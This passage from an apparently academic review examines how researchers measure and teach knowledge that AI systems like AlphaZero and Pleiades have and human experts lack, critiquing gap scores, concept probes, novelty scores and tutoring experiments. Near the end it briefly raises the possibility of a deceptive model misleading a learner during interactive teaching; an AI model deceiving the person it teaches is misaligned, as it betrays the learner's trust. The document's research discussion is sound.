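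Small random errors in the AI's estimates also make it look better than it is. Suppose two moves are equally good, and the AI's estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the AI picks the move with the higher estimate, a human who plays the other one will show a gap of about 1.1 points on average, even though the true gap is zero. This is a large error compared with a median gap of 1.68. Having a second program value both moves would remove the bias, provided it does not make the same errors as the first.

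Sometimes the AI rates the human's move above its own, which gives a negative gap. This can happen when it searches further after the human's move than it did when choosing its own. *Zugwise* (2026), a system that reads handwritten chess scoresheets, sets such results to zero. That makes sense for its purpose, but in a study of experts it would raise the average gap by discarding errors in the human's favour while keeping those in the AI's favour.

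The score also depends on which engine judges the moves and on its search settings. The lighter version of Stockfish that *Zugwise* tested found fewer large losses than the full version. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish 16 in two ways that took about the same total time. Its tournament rating was 2,711 when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, and 2,935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves. A study should therefore report the program, version and search settings, and use the same ones for every move, including those from before and after any teaching, because a change in any of them could otherwise be mistaken for learning.

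A judge that is only as good as the experts cannot score their decisions accurately. When it disagrees with an expert, the expert will be right about half the time, but the score will count nearly every disagreement as the expert's error. An expert who became better than the judge would disagree with it more often and could appear to get worse. This limits the use of the Human–AI Gap in medicine and other fields where AI systems are close to expert level. The judge must also still be clearly stronger than the learners after they have been taught.

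### The best move for someone who has to play on

*Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engine-based scores measure how good a move is if the engine plays both sides from then on, so they don't account for how difficult the position is for people. A move can have the highest score and still be a bad choice for a player who cannot find the follow-up.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled this difficulty. In his model, the probability that a player finds the best move over the second best is

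p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ is the difference in value between the two moves, and Δ₀ describes how small a difference the player can notice. He set Δ₀ at 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. Suppose the best move is 30 centipawns better at each of the next eight turns, counting both sides. An expert has a 95% chance of finding it each time and a 68% chance of finding all eight. For a beginner, the chances are 57% and about 1%.

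Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. It predicted that beginners and intermediate players would struggle with most of the program's recommended lines, while experts would struggle mainly in roughly level positions. About 64% of the positions were roughly level, with neither side ahead by as much as a pawn, so experts would often face this difficulty. However, the values of Δ₀ are rough, and he did not test whether players at each level could find the lines.

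A smaller gap therefore does not guarantee better results for a learner. Someone could copy the AI's ambitious moves, score very well on them, and then lose because they did not understand what to do next. Researchers can check for this by also scoring the moves that follow, or by having the learner play out the position against a person.

A stronger judge would not fix the problem. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024) notes that a program able to search chess completely would rate every position as a win, draw or loss. Any move that kept a draw would then have a gap of zero, whether it ended the game at once or gave the opponent twenty chances to go wrong. The grandmaster's objection to AlphaZero's drawing pawn move rests on that difference, which a perfect judge's scores would not show.

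### Rerunning the AI without search

The Human–AI Gap reflects both the AI's knowledge and its calculation, and switching off the search helps to separate the two here as well. If the program still finds the better move, the network's knowledge may be enough, but if it needs thousands of simulated continuations, calculation probably explains more of the difference.

AlphaGo Zero is the classic example of how much search can strengthen a network. Its network alone had a rating of 3,055, below that of the top professionals. With search, it reached 5,185, which made it too strong for even the best humans to beat.

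How much search a program needs to play at a superhuman level depends on its network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* estimated the strength of several KataGo networks trained to resist attacks like those described above. One passed the highest human rating with 64 simulated continuations per move. Another was just below that rating with 32,768 and passed it with 65,536, about a thousand times as many as the first.

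Newer chess networks can do some of what once required search without searching. The ratings below come from Ruoss and colleagues and from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which anchors its scale to one of the networks in the earlier tournament. "Value only" means trying each legal move once and choosing the move whose resulting position gets the highest value from the network.

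| Network | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, in the 2024 tournament | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela with the Chessformer design, 2026 | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

The 2026 network, looking only one move ahead, plays about as well as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations. What counts as knowledge rather than calculation thus changes as training improves, and a result for one network may not hold for its successor. Further progress without search has been slow. In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues added about 17 points to the Chessformer network's 2,374 by training it further through self-play. They caution that nobody has tested these search-free networks at classical time limits, so it is unclear how the networks would do against grandmasters with hours to think.

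The same test can divide the gap on a single move. The full program chooses one move, the network alone chooses another, and the human chooses a third. If the full program values all three, then

Gap = [V(full program) − V(network alone)] + [V(network alone) − V(human)]

In the earlier example, the full program's move was worth 56% and the human's 52.5%. If the network's own choice is worth 54%, search accounts for 2 points of the 3.5-point gap and the network for 1.5. When the network alone is weaker than the professionals, as AlphaGo Zero's was, the network's part of the gap will often be negative. Positions where it is positive are good places to look for knowledge the professionals lack.

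This division is only approximate, because people calculate too and some networks look ahead internally. The comparison is fairer if the human has just a few seconds to choose.

The network can also find the right move and then choose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the moves that Leela's network favoured at each layer while it was solving chess puzzles. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move, but the final output was another, often safer and quieter, move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken the preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Its value output had rated the right move above the chosen one in 97% of them. A test that uses only the policy would count all of these puzzles as gaps in the network's knowledge, so it is better to run the value-only version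 as well.

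## Finding what the AI knows that experts do not

Scoring moves can reveal positions where a network may know something that professionals don't, but the scores can't show what it is. To find out, researchers examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce. They can look for ideas that people already have names for, or search for patterns first and then check whether people know them.

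### Probing for known concepts

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used it to look for human chess concepts. They represented each concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. One function gives 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 functions themselves and took others from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation formula has separate terms for concepts such as king safety and piece mobility.

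For each concept and each layer, they then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from the layer's activations:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w contains a weight for each, and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues left the network unchanged and chose the weights that best predicted the concept in up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushed most weights towards zero. If the probe also predicts well in new positions, the layer must contain information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

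A probe might succeed even if the network hasn't learned the concept, either because the concept is easy to read from the board or because a large enough list of numbers can predict almost anything. To check, the researchers ran the same probes on the raw input and on a network with random parameters. Probes for many concepts scored low on both and much higher on the trained network. Their scores typically stayed low for about the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. AlphaZero learned these concepts without seeing a human game, so the overlap M∩H extends well beyond the openings it rediscovered.

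A successful probe shows that a network represents a concept, but in the sense used here, a machine knows a concept only if it also uses it. To test whether AlphaZero uses the concepts it represents, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its value output from them. Material, mobility and king safety all helped, but Stockfish's "imbalance" term, which rewards certain combinations of pieces, contributed almost nothing. Probes could recover imbalance from the network's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, so AlphaZero seems to compute it without relying on it to judge positions.

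Probing cannot find M−H, the knowledge that the AI has and humans lack, because researchers have to define a concept before they can probe for it. It can only suggest where to search. Most probe scores stopped rising by about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 layers, so the later layers may compute concepts that researchers did not test for. As AlphaZero got stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's activations and then harder again. AlphaZero may have developed a better notion of a threat, or it may have stored the same notion in a form that a weighted sum of activations cannot recover.

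A program can differ from a human formula without containing any new knowledge. McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's network, and looked at the positions where the probe made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange, as any chess player would know to do. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to, because its search continues until the exchange is over.

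### Searching for concepts without names

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero without starting from a list of human ones. They assumed that when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, some concept underlies the choice and shows up more strongly in the activations along the chosen line.

To find positions likely to involve advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues searched 1,308 AlphaZero games and kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier version chose different moves. The earlier version was only 75 Elo points weaker, so AlphaZero's choice of move in these positions changed late in training, when it was already strong. Under the Elo formula, a 75-point lead gives the final version an expected score of about 0.61. The preprint reports 0.68, which would require a lead of about 131 points. The two versions were therefore closer in strength than the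 preprint suggests, and in some of the positions both moves may have been about equally good.

For each position, the researchers took the first 5 or 10 moves, counting both sides, of the line AlphaZero's search selected. They compared it with inferior lines from the same search tree, some branching off at the first move and others later. To exclude lines that were nearly as good, they required a difference of at least 0.20 in estimated value, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, or at least 10% in search visits, or both.

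They then looked for a concept vector v, a direction in the space of activations, by solving this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every depth t and every branching point j

Here z⁺(t) denotes the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) denotes the activations at the same depth in an inferior line that branched off at move j. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high as every inferior line at every step. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it tends to leave most entries at zero, which keeps irrelevant activations out of the concept.

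As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero, because both sides of each inequality are then zero and ‖v‖₁ is as small as it can be. A working version needs an extra condition, such as requiring the preferred line to score higher by at least 1.

Here is an invented example with that margin and only three activations. After one move, the preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by (2, 0, 1). This comparison alone gives v = (0.5, 0, 0), because the first activation differs most. After two moves, the differences are (−1, 0, 1), and (0.5, 0, 0) fails because it gives the preferred line a lower score. The smallest vector that meets the margin in both comparisons is (0, 0, 1). Each added comparison can rule out more vectors that fit by accident.

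Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The preferred line should then contain less of the concept than the inferior line, so Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality.

The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In new positions, the vectors from layer 19 satisfied 99% of comparisons for the presence of a particular piece, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Random vectors would average 50%. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations in the direction of a strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because it shows that the direction affects the network's moves.

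There are fewer separate ideas than vectors. Schut and colleagues compared 1,371 vectors, including those for human concepts, and dropped 580 because they were almost perfectly correlated with others.

### Comparing human games with AlphaZero's

A concept found without human labels may still be familiar to every chess player. To see where unfamiliar concepts might be, Schut and colleagues took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, and ran both sets through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they put each set's activations in a separate table, with a row for each position.

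They then calculated the rank of each table, which is the number of independent directions its rows contain. If every row were a mixture of the same two patterns, the rank would be 2, however many rows there were.

| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last before policy and value separate) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
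| 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games contain 412 more directions than human games at layer 19 and 227 more at layer 23, or about 5% and 3% more. The ranks of the inputs are almost identical, so the difference does not seem to come from more varied board positions. Schut and colleagues used the rank as a rough measure of the number of concepts and searched for new ones in these two layers.

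The comparison is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. Rank counts directions without identifying them, so the human games and AlphaZero's games could share nearly all their directions. They could also share none, because the two ranks at layer 19 add up to 16,126, which is less than the 16,384 dimensions available. Rank also counts a direction the same whether the activations vary a little or a lot along it. And because AlphaZero trained on its own games, its network may respond in more varied ways to the kinds of positions it trained on.

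Comparing two separate samples of human games would be a useful check. If their ranks also differed by several hundred, a difference of 412 would mean little.

### The novelty score

The novelty score tests individual concepts. It measures how much better a concept vector can be rebuilt from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

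The hᵢ are the k main directions in the human games, and the aᵢ are the k main directions in AlphaZero's. The coefficients βᵢ and γᵢ rebuild v as closely as possible. Each term is the squared length of the remainder, so a positive score means that AlphaZero's directions rebuild v more closely than the human ones.

For a three-dimensional example, suppose human games contain the directions e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0), while AlphaZero's games contain e₁ and e₃ = (0, 0, 1). The concept vector is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The closest combination of the human directions is (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.8), with a squared length of 0.64. AlphaZero's directions reconstruct the vector exactly, so their remainder is 0 and the novelty score is 0.64 − 0 = 0.64. A concept of (0.6, 0.8, 0) would score −0.64, and one of (1, 0, 0) would score 0 because both sets of directions contain it.

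The main directions come from a singular value decomposition, which writes a table of activations as Z = UΣVᵀ and ranks the directions by how much of the activations they account for. Schut and colleagues' formula takes the directions from the columns of U. But if each row of the table is a position, they should come from the columns of V (the right singular vectors). These have 16,384 entries, one for each activation, as does a concept vector at layer 19, while the columns of U have 17,184, one for each position. The columns of U would be correct if the table had a column for each position instead.

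Using more directions makes any vector easier to rebuild, so the researchers used the same number k for both sides. They accepted a concept only if its score was positive for each of several values of k. A separate filter for teachability had already removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

The test is fairly easy to pass. A score of 0.001 is enough, even though it means human games contain almost as much of the concept as AlphaZero's do. Scores are also comparable only between vectors of the same length, because doubling a vector's length quadruples its score. The test also favors AlphaZero's games, because the concept vectors came from them. Researchers could measure this advantage by extracting concept vectors from human games in the same way and scoring those. If many of them also had positive scores,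 a positive score would be weak evidence of novelty.

### Does a positive score mean that experts lack the concept?

Schut and colleagues used human games because asking people whether an idea is new invites subjective answers. But they ran those games through AlphaZero's network, so the score shows which patterns arise in human play, as the network represents them, and doesn't directly measure what people know. An idea may look new because grandmasters know it but avoid it as too risky without a computer's ability to calculate. A pattern can also arise in human games without any player having understood it, which would make a new idea look known.

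The method also assumes that concepts are linear, meaning that a single direction can represent each one. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption but say it has a lot of support, because researchers have found many complex concepts this way in different kinds of networks. They accept that they may have missed other concepts. Their reply is a good defence of the concepts they did find, but the search cannot measure the size of M−H because nobody knows how many concepts it missed.

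A harder objection is that a "new" concept may be a new combination of old ones. In one of the study's positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness like this. In one continuation, however, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and White would be losing if that pawn had not moved.

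Schut and colleagues reply that familiar ideas can still form a new concept when they apply to particular positions that people would normally play differently. They add that any concept will sound familiar when described in words, because the words already have meanings. The first point is convincing, since players who know about weaknesses and sacrifices can still miss this plan. The second makes the claim of novelty harder to test, because it could be used to defend any concept that sounded familiar.

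A positive novelty score does not show whether a concept is a new idea or a new use of old ones. The score does reject a concept that is simply a sum of the main directions in human games, because those directions would rebuild it perfectly. But a network can also use a separate direction for a combination of familiar features, and that combination could get a high score. Both new ideas and new uses of old ones belong to the knowledge gap, but a teacher would need to know which one the learner is missing.

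The meaning of a concept vector can be hard to determine. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the positions for one of their concepts have no obvious common theme. They tried to explain such concepts by linking them to human ones that tend to occur in the same positions. For example, they linked the concept behind the bishop manoeuvre to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But the full map contained 29% of all possible links, so a few links do little to narrow down what a concept means.

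A concept could also be peculiar to one trained network. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies in the Ruy Lopez, a popular chess opening. Many players consider the knight move Nf6 and the pawn move a6 equally good for Black's third move. Two of the networks gave Nf6 a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a6 more than 85%. A network's strong preference can therefore be an accident of training. Searching another, separately trained network for the same concept would help rule this out.

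### New words for machine concepts

Researchers who name a machine's concept after the closest human one may overlook how the two differ. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that machine concepts need new words. Their example is a "sentiment neuron", a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new name would remind people that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out.

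They also propose a way to create such words. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They add a new word, use it in prompts, and adjust its embedding until the model responds as desired. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma, an open Google language model, answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word to mean "good" by Gemma's own standard, using the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe, it wrote an effusive one in the first case and refused in the second.

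The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. It shows that the word conveys some of Gemma's standard for a good answer. Repeating the test with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the new word conveys anything more.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may always be possible to use a long description in existing words instead of a new word, but they think the description would be too cumbersome. A single word is easy to combine with others, as in a request for an answer that is good in the machine's sense but short. This argument is about convenience and doesn't show that any machine concept is impossible to put into existing words.

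A model may be able to explain what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven behaviours in a small version of Gemma, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, a word produced 92% of the change in behaviour shown in its training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and had a larger model summarise its replies. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the behaviour still appeared, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

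The descriptions produced 83% of the change on average, compared with 39% for the best one-word synonyms. Results varied a lot between concepts. One new word made Gemma use "like" about as often as the training examples did, but its description produced only 32% of the effect. A model can therefore act on a concept without describing it well, so researchers should test its explanations before using them to teach people.

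Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. The synonym made no sense to people, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It is a small but clear case of something that machines represented and used and people did not know. It has little value to anyone who can ask for a short answer, so a concept in M−H is not necessarily worth learning.

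Most of these experiments used behaviours that people already understand, so they were tests of the method. In one that came closer to a concept people lack, the researchers trained a word to mean "an answer that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable", a property with no simple description. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. But the learner was another model, and no person had to understand what made the answers more probable.

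*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests how a person might learn a concept that an AI knows and experts do not. It describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that could talk, name a new chess concept, and discuss it with a player.

### A biomarker found inside a model

In science, people may be able to measure an AI's concept themselves. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, learned from human DNA and the chemical marks on it. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) reports that the model detects Alzheimer's disease with high accuracy from fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood.

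In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, described its investigation of what Pleiades was detecting. According to Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page, the model based its decisions mainly on patterns in the lengths of the DNA fragments. The researchers then built a much simpler model that used only fragment lengths. It achieved an AUROC of 0.78, meaning it would give a random person with Alzheimer's a higher score than a random person without it 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Goodfire reports that the simple model also worked in an independent group of people.

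This is a more direct test than a novelty score, because doctors could use fragment lengths without consulting Pleiades. It doesn't show whether the finding was new to experts, but a search of the medical literature can help to answer that. Goodfire calls fragment patterns a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's. As in chess, the discovery combines familiar ideas, since cancer researchers were already using these patterns to look for tumours. The new part is the link to Alzheimer's.

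Fragment lengths could also be a proxy for something else. GEN reports that Pleiades can identify which cells a fragment came from, and that fragments from brain and immune cells help to predict Alzheimer's. If different cells leave fragments of different lengths, the simple model may be detecting the same signal indirectly. Lengths can also depend on how a laboratory collects and stores blood. The independent group makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to one data set, but it wouldn't reveal a difference in handling that affected both groups.

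The simple model may capture only part of the information Pleiades uses. Researchers can estimate how much by testing both models on the same people. Suppose Pleiades had an AUROC of 0.85. It would be 0.35 above chance, compared with 0.28 for the simple model, so fragment lengths alone could reproduce 80% of Pleiades's advantage over guessing, leaving 20% to be explained.

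## Choosing what to teach and how to present it

A concept that is new to people may still be useless for teaching, because it applies to only one chess position or depends on calculation that nobody can do. Grandmasters have little time, so researchers can try only a few concepts on them. Schut and colleagues therefore tested each candidate concept on another neural network first.

### Teaching a weaker AlphaZero

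For each concept vector, Schut and colleagues collected prototypes, which are chess positions that show the concept clearly. A position qualified if its lines of play met the same condition used to derive the vector. They randomly split the prototypes into training and test sets.

The student was a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training, because an untrained network would have had too much else to learn. The researchers chose the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, so the student could play chess but rarely found the moves the concept called for.

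They then trained the student to imitate the final version's policy on the training prototypes by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(t, s) = Σ t(m) log(t(m) / s(m))

Here t(m) is the probability the teacher gives to move m, s(m) is the probability the student gives it, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the student gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the divergence is about 1.03. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.03. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched exactly.

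Finally, the researchers counted how often the student chose the teacher's move in the test positions. Almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so they also trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on prototypes improved much more on the concept than the one trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 further iterations of self-play.

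The comparison with random positions also controls for how the researchers chose the student. They picked a checkpoint that scored low on the test positions. That low score may have been partly due to chance, in which case more training of any kind would tend to raise it. Both students started from the same checkpoint, so this effect would apply to both. But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the student trained on random positions did. Some of its progress was therefore general, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive.

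Out of every 1,000 candidate concepts, about 24 passed this filter and 17 also passed the novelty test. This doesn't mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many of the original vectors may have represented known concepts or applied to only one position, as Schut and colleagues note. They also link the 97.6% removal rate to the 20% rule for choosing a student, not to a required amount of improvement, so the rate doesn't measure how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

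### Would a person learn the same concepts?

An earlier version of AlphaZero is easier to teach than a grandmaster because it has the same design as its teacher and already represents chess in a similar way. It also receives the teacher's probability for every move and can be trained on the examples dozens of times. A grandmaster sees a handful of positions and has to work out what they have in common.

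The two AlphaZeros also have the same training objective. Schut and colleagues point out in their preprint that AlphaZero's training doesn't penalize slow wins, so the network sometimes chooses long strategic plans where a person would simplify the position and finish the game. They suspect that some of the resulting concepts are too complex for people to learn easily. The same training would not discourage a student network from using those concepts.

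The filter could also reject concepts that people can learn. The student network had only moves to imitate, while a person can use a verbal explanation or compare a new idea with one from another opening.

The grandmasters later improved on 8 of the 13 concepts they studied, but all 13 had passed the filter. To find out whether the filter predicts human learning, researchers would also have to teach people some of the concepts that failed it and see whether they learn those less well.

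The filter also doesn't measure how much a concept improves play. It counts matching moves, so a concept that helps slightly in rare positions can pass as easily as one that would win many more games.

### Choosing tips by how much they would help

Another approach starts with people's mistakes and looks for the advice that would do most to correct them. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, tried this in a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each worker is good at some jobs and slow at others, so leaving someone idle can be better than giving them the wrong job.

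The researchers first worked out the best possible strategy with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. They then considered short rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that", and estimated each rule's benefit from records of people's games:

benefit ≈ average per game of Σ [Q(s, tip's action) − Q(s, player's action)]

Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly afterwards. Where the rule doesn't apply, the difference is zero. The formula resembles the Human–AI Gap, except that it adds up the gains from one rule across a whole game. A rule that saves one point in each of 50 situations would score higher than a rule that saves 20 points once. The estimate assumes that following the rule won't greatly change the situations people face later.

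Bastani and colleagues collected games from 355 people who received no tips, then ran two randomised experiments with new players. In one, 1,317 people played three rounds with the full kitchen. In the other, 1,011 people played two rounds with the full kitchen and four without the chef. Each player received the algorithm's tip, a tip chosen by experienced players, a tip that simply copied common actions in the best strategy, or no tip.

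With a full kitchen, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. In the final round, 35% of the players who saw this tip achieved the best possible time, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. The kitchen without a chef was much harder, and the algorithm's tip was "Server should cook twice". Of the players who saw that tip, 19% reached the best possible time of 34 steps, compared with less than 1% of everyone else. Players with the tip averaged 37.1 steps. Players without a tip took four rounds to reach the level this group reached in the first round.

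The experienced players had recommended that the server cook once. They had chosen this from a list of 13 or 14 tips that included the best one, which they failed to recognise. The imitation tip, "Sous-chef should plate twice", was part of the best strategy but made players perform worse. It described a step near the end of the game, when it is too late to save much time. The difference between the two algorithms' tips is a good argument for choosing lessons by their value, which the teachability filter does not do.

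At first, many players ignored the tip to let the server cook, because the server cooks slowly and they had just learned not to assign it that task. The share who followed the tip more than doubled over four rounds. More people followed the experienced players' tip, but people who received no tip did what it recommended at a similar rate, so it mostly recommended what players would have done anyway. Advice that people readily accept may tell them little they don't already know.

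The tip stayed available during the final round, so better times alone do not show that players had learned anything lasting. Stronger evidence is that players with the algorithm's tip were more likely to discover that the server should chop once, a part of the best strategy that no group saw as a tip.

### Teaching people how to plan

A tutor can also correct how people plan. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor for a game in which the player moves a spider through a web to collect rewards. The rewards are hidden, and the player pays $1 of game money for each one they click to reveal. These clicks show part of the player's planning.

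Each route has three steps. Rewards range from −4 to +4 on the first, −8 to +8 on the second and −48 to +48 on the third, so the last step matters most. The researchers computed the strategy that best balances rewards against the cost of looking. The strategy is to check the ends of the routes first and, as soon as a +48 is found, take the route to it without checking anything else.

After each click, the tutor compared the click's value with that of the best one available. A poor click caused a delay that grew with the size of the mistake, and the tutor highlighted the places the player should have checked. Players who moved without checking anything had to wait 42 seconds. A second group received similar feedback on their first move instead of their clicks, and a third practised without feedback.

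Everyone then took a test without help. The scores below run from 0 (choosing routes at random) to 100 (the best strategy, or a close approximation to it).

| Test | People recruited | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning | 297 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Flight planning, a day later | 297 | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
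| Game with equal rewards at every step | 179 | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 1,380 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Each row is a separate experiment with different people. In the fourth, participants also trained on the new game. Feedback on planning worked better than practice alone in all five experiments. It also worked better than feedback on moves in all but the road trip experiment, where the difference was not statistically significant.

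In the first experiment, people who had feedback on their planning started planning from the end of a route in 97.7% of test rounds, compared with 66.1% for those who only practised. This difference accounted for the whole improvement in their scores, so the tutor had helped them by teaching them where to look, and they did not need to think harder.

The benefit shrank as the test became less like the training. In the original game, the tutor closed about three-quarters of the gap between practice alone and the best strategy. On the road trip it closed about 15%, even though looking first at the final destinations was still a good idea. Callaway and colleagues expect transfer to real life to be weaker still, because both tasks were in the same online session and people could guess that they were related. In a further experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it no longer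 helped much.

These results come from members of the public doing tasks that a computer can solve or nearly solve. Neither the kitchen tips nor the planning tutor had to improve on what a world-class expert already knew.

### Answers, lines of play, rules and dialogue

Giving an AI's answer is the simplest way to present its knowledge, but it can teach very little. People in the spider game who learned which way they should have moved did no better afterwards than people who learned nothing. A grandmaster who sees that AlphaZero would play Qc1 may likewise remember the move without knowing when to play something similar.

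Better information is not always enough either. Callaway and colleagues tested the two parts of their planning feedback separately in an experiment with 417 people. People without feedback scored 75.8. Those who saw only which clicks would have been best scored 71.8, and those who had only the delays scored 77.7, neither significantly different from no feedback. People who had both scored 87.5. The delay may have given them a reason to pay attention to the correction, though a grandmaster studying voluntarily might not need one.

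Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters by returning to puzzles each had already tried and showing them the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. The researchers chose this method because it was simple and avoided the risk of a faulty explanation. It also suited chess players, who are used to learning from puzzles. But the researchers didn't show the grandmasters which puzzles shared a concept, so the grandmasters had to find the common idea themselves.

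A line of play shows what happens if both sides follow AlphaZero's choices, but it may not show why the grandmaster's own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. Go professionals have been able to do this with strong Go programs since those became public, and their play has improved.

A rule is quicker to learn than a set of examples, and it is easy to check whether someone follows it. Rules work well in a kitchen with three workers, but in chess a short rule would leave out most of what makes an idea work. For example, "Move your queen away from the attack and regroup" describes Qc1 fairly well but would be terrible advice in most positions. The people who kept using their planning strategy in the wrong setting had a similar problem, so a teacher should include examples where the rule does not apply.

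In a dialogue, the teacher can adapt the lesson to the learner's responses. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues proposed this approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). They define agentic interpretability as a conversation in which a language model actively helps a person understand it, using its estimate of what that person knows. The person, in turn, comes to understand the model better. The model can keep an explicit record of what the person understands or rely on what they have said so far.

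In one example, a talking AlphaZero teaches a player who understands sacrifices but has trouble with complex positional play. The program would detect this and set puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. The player could ask questions, and the answers would help the program choose the next puzzle. This approach addresses a weakness of the grandmaster study, in which the lesson stayed the same whatever the player had misunderstood.

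The proposal is an argument for a research programme, and no teaching experiment supports it yet. It also depends on a model that cooperates and can explain itself. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead the learner, and that models often cannot explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers can use grammar they cannot explain.

They also warn that such teaching is hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies are part of the method. They call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people who start with the same question may have completely different conversations, and a small change in wording can change the model's answer. This makes it difficult to repeat a lesson exactly or work out which part helped.

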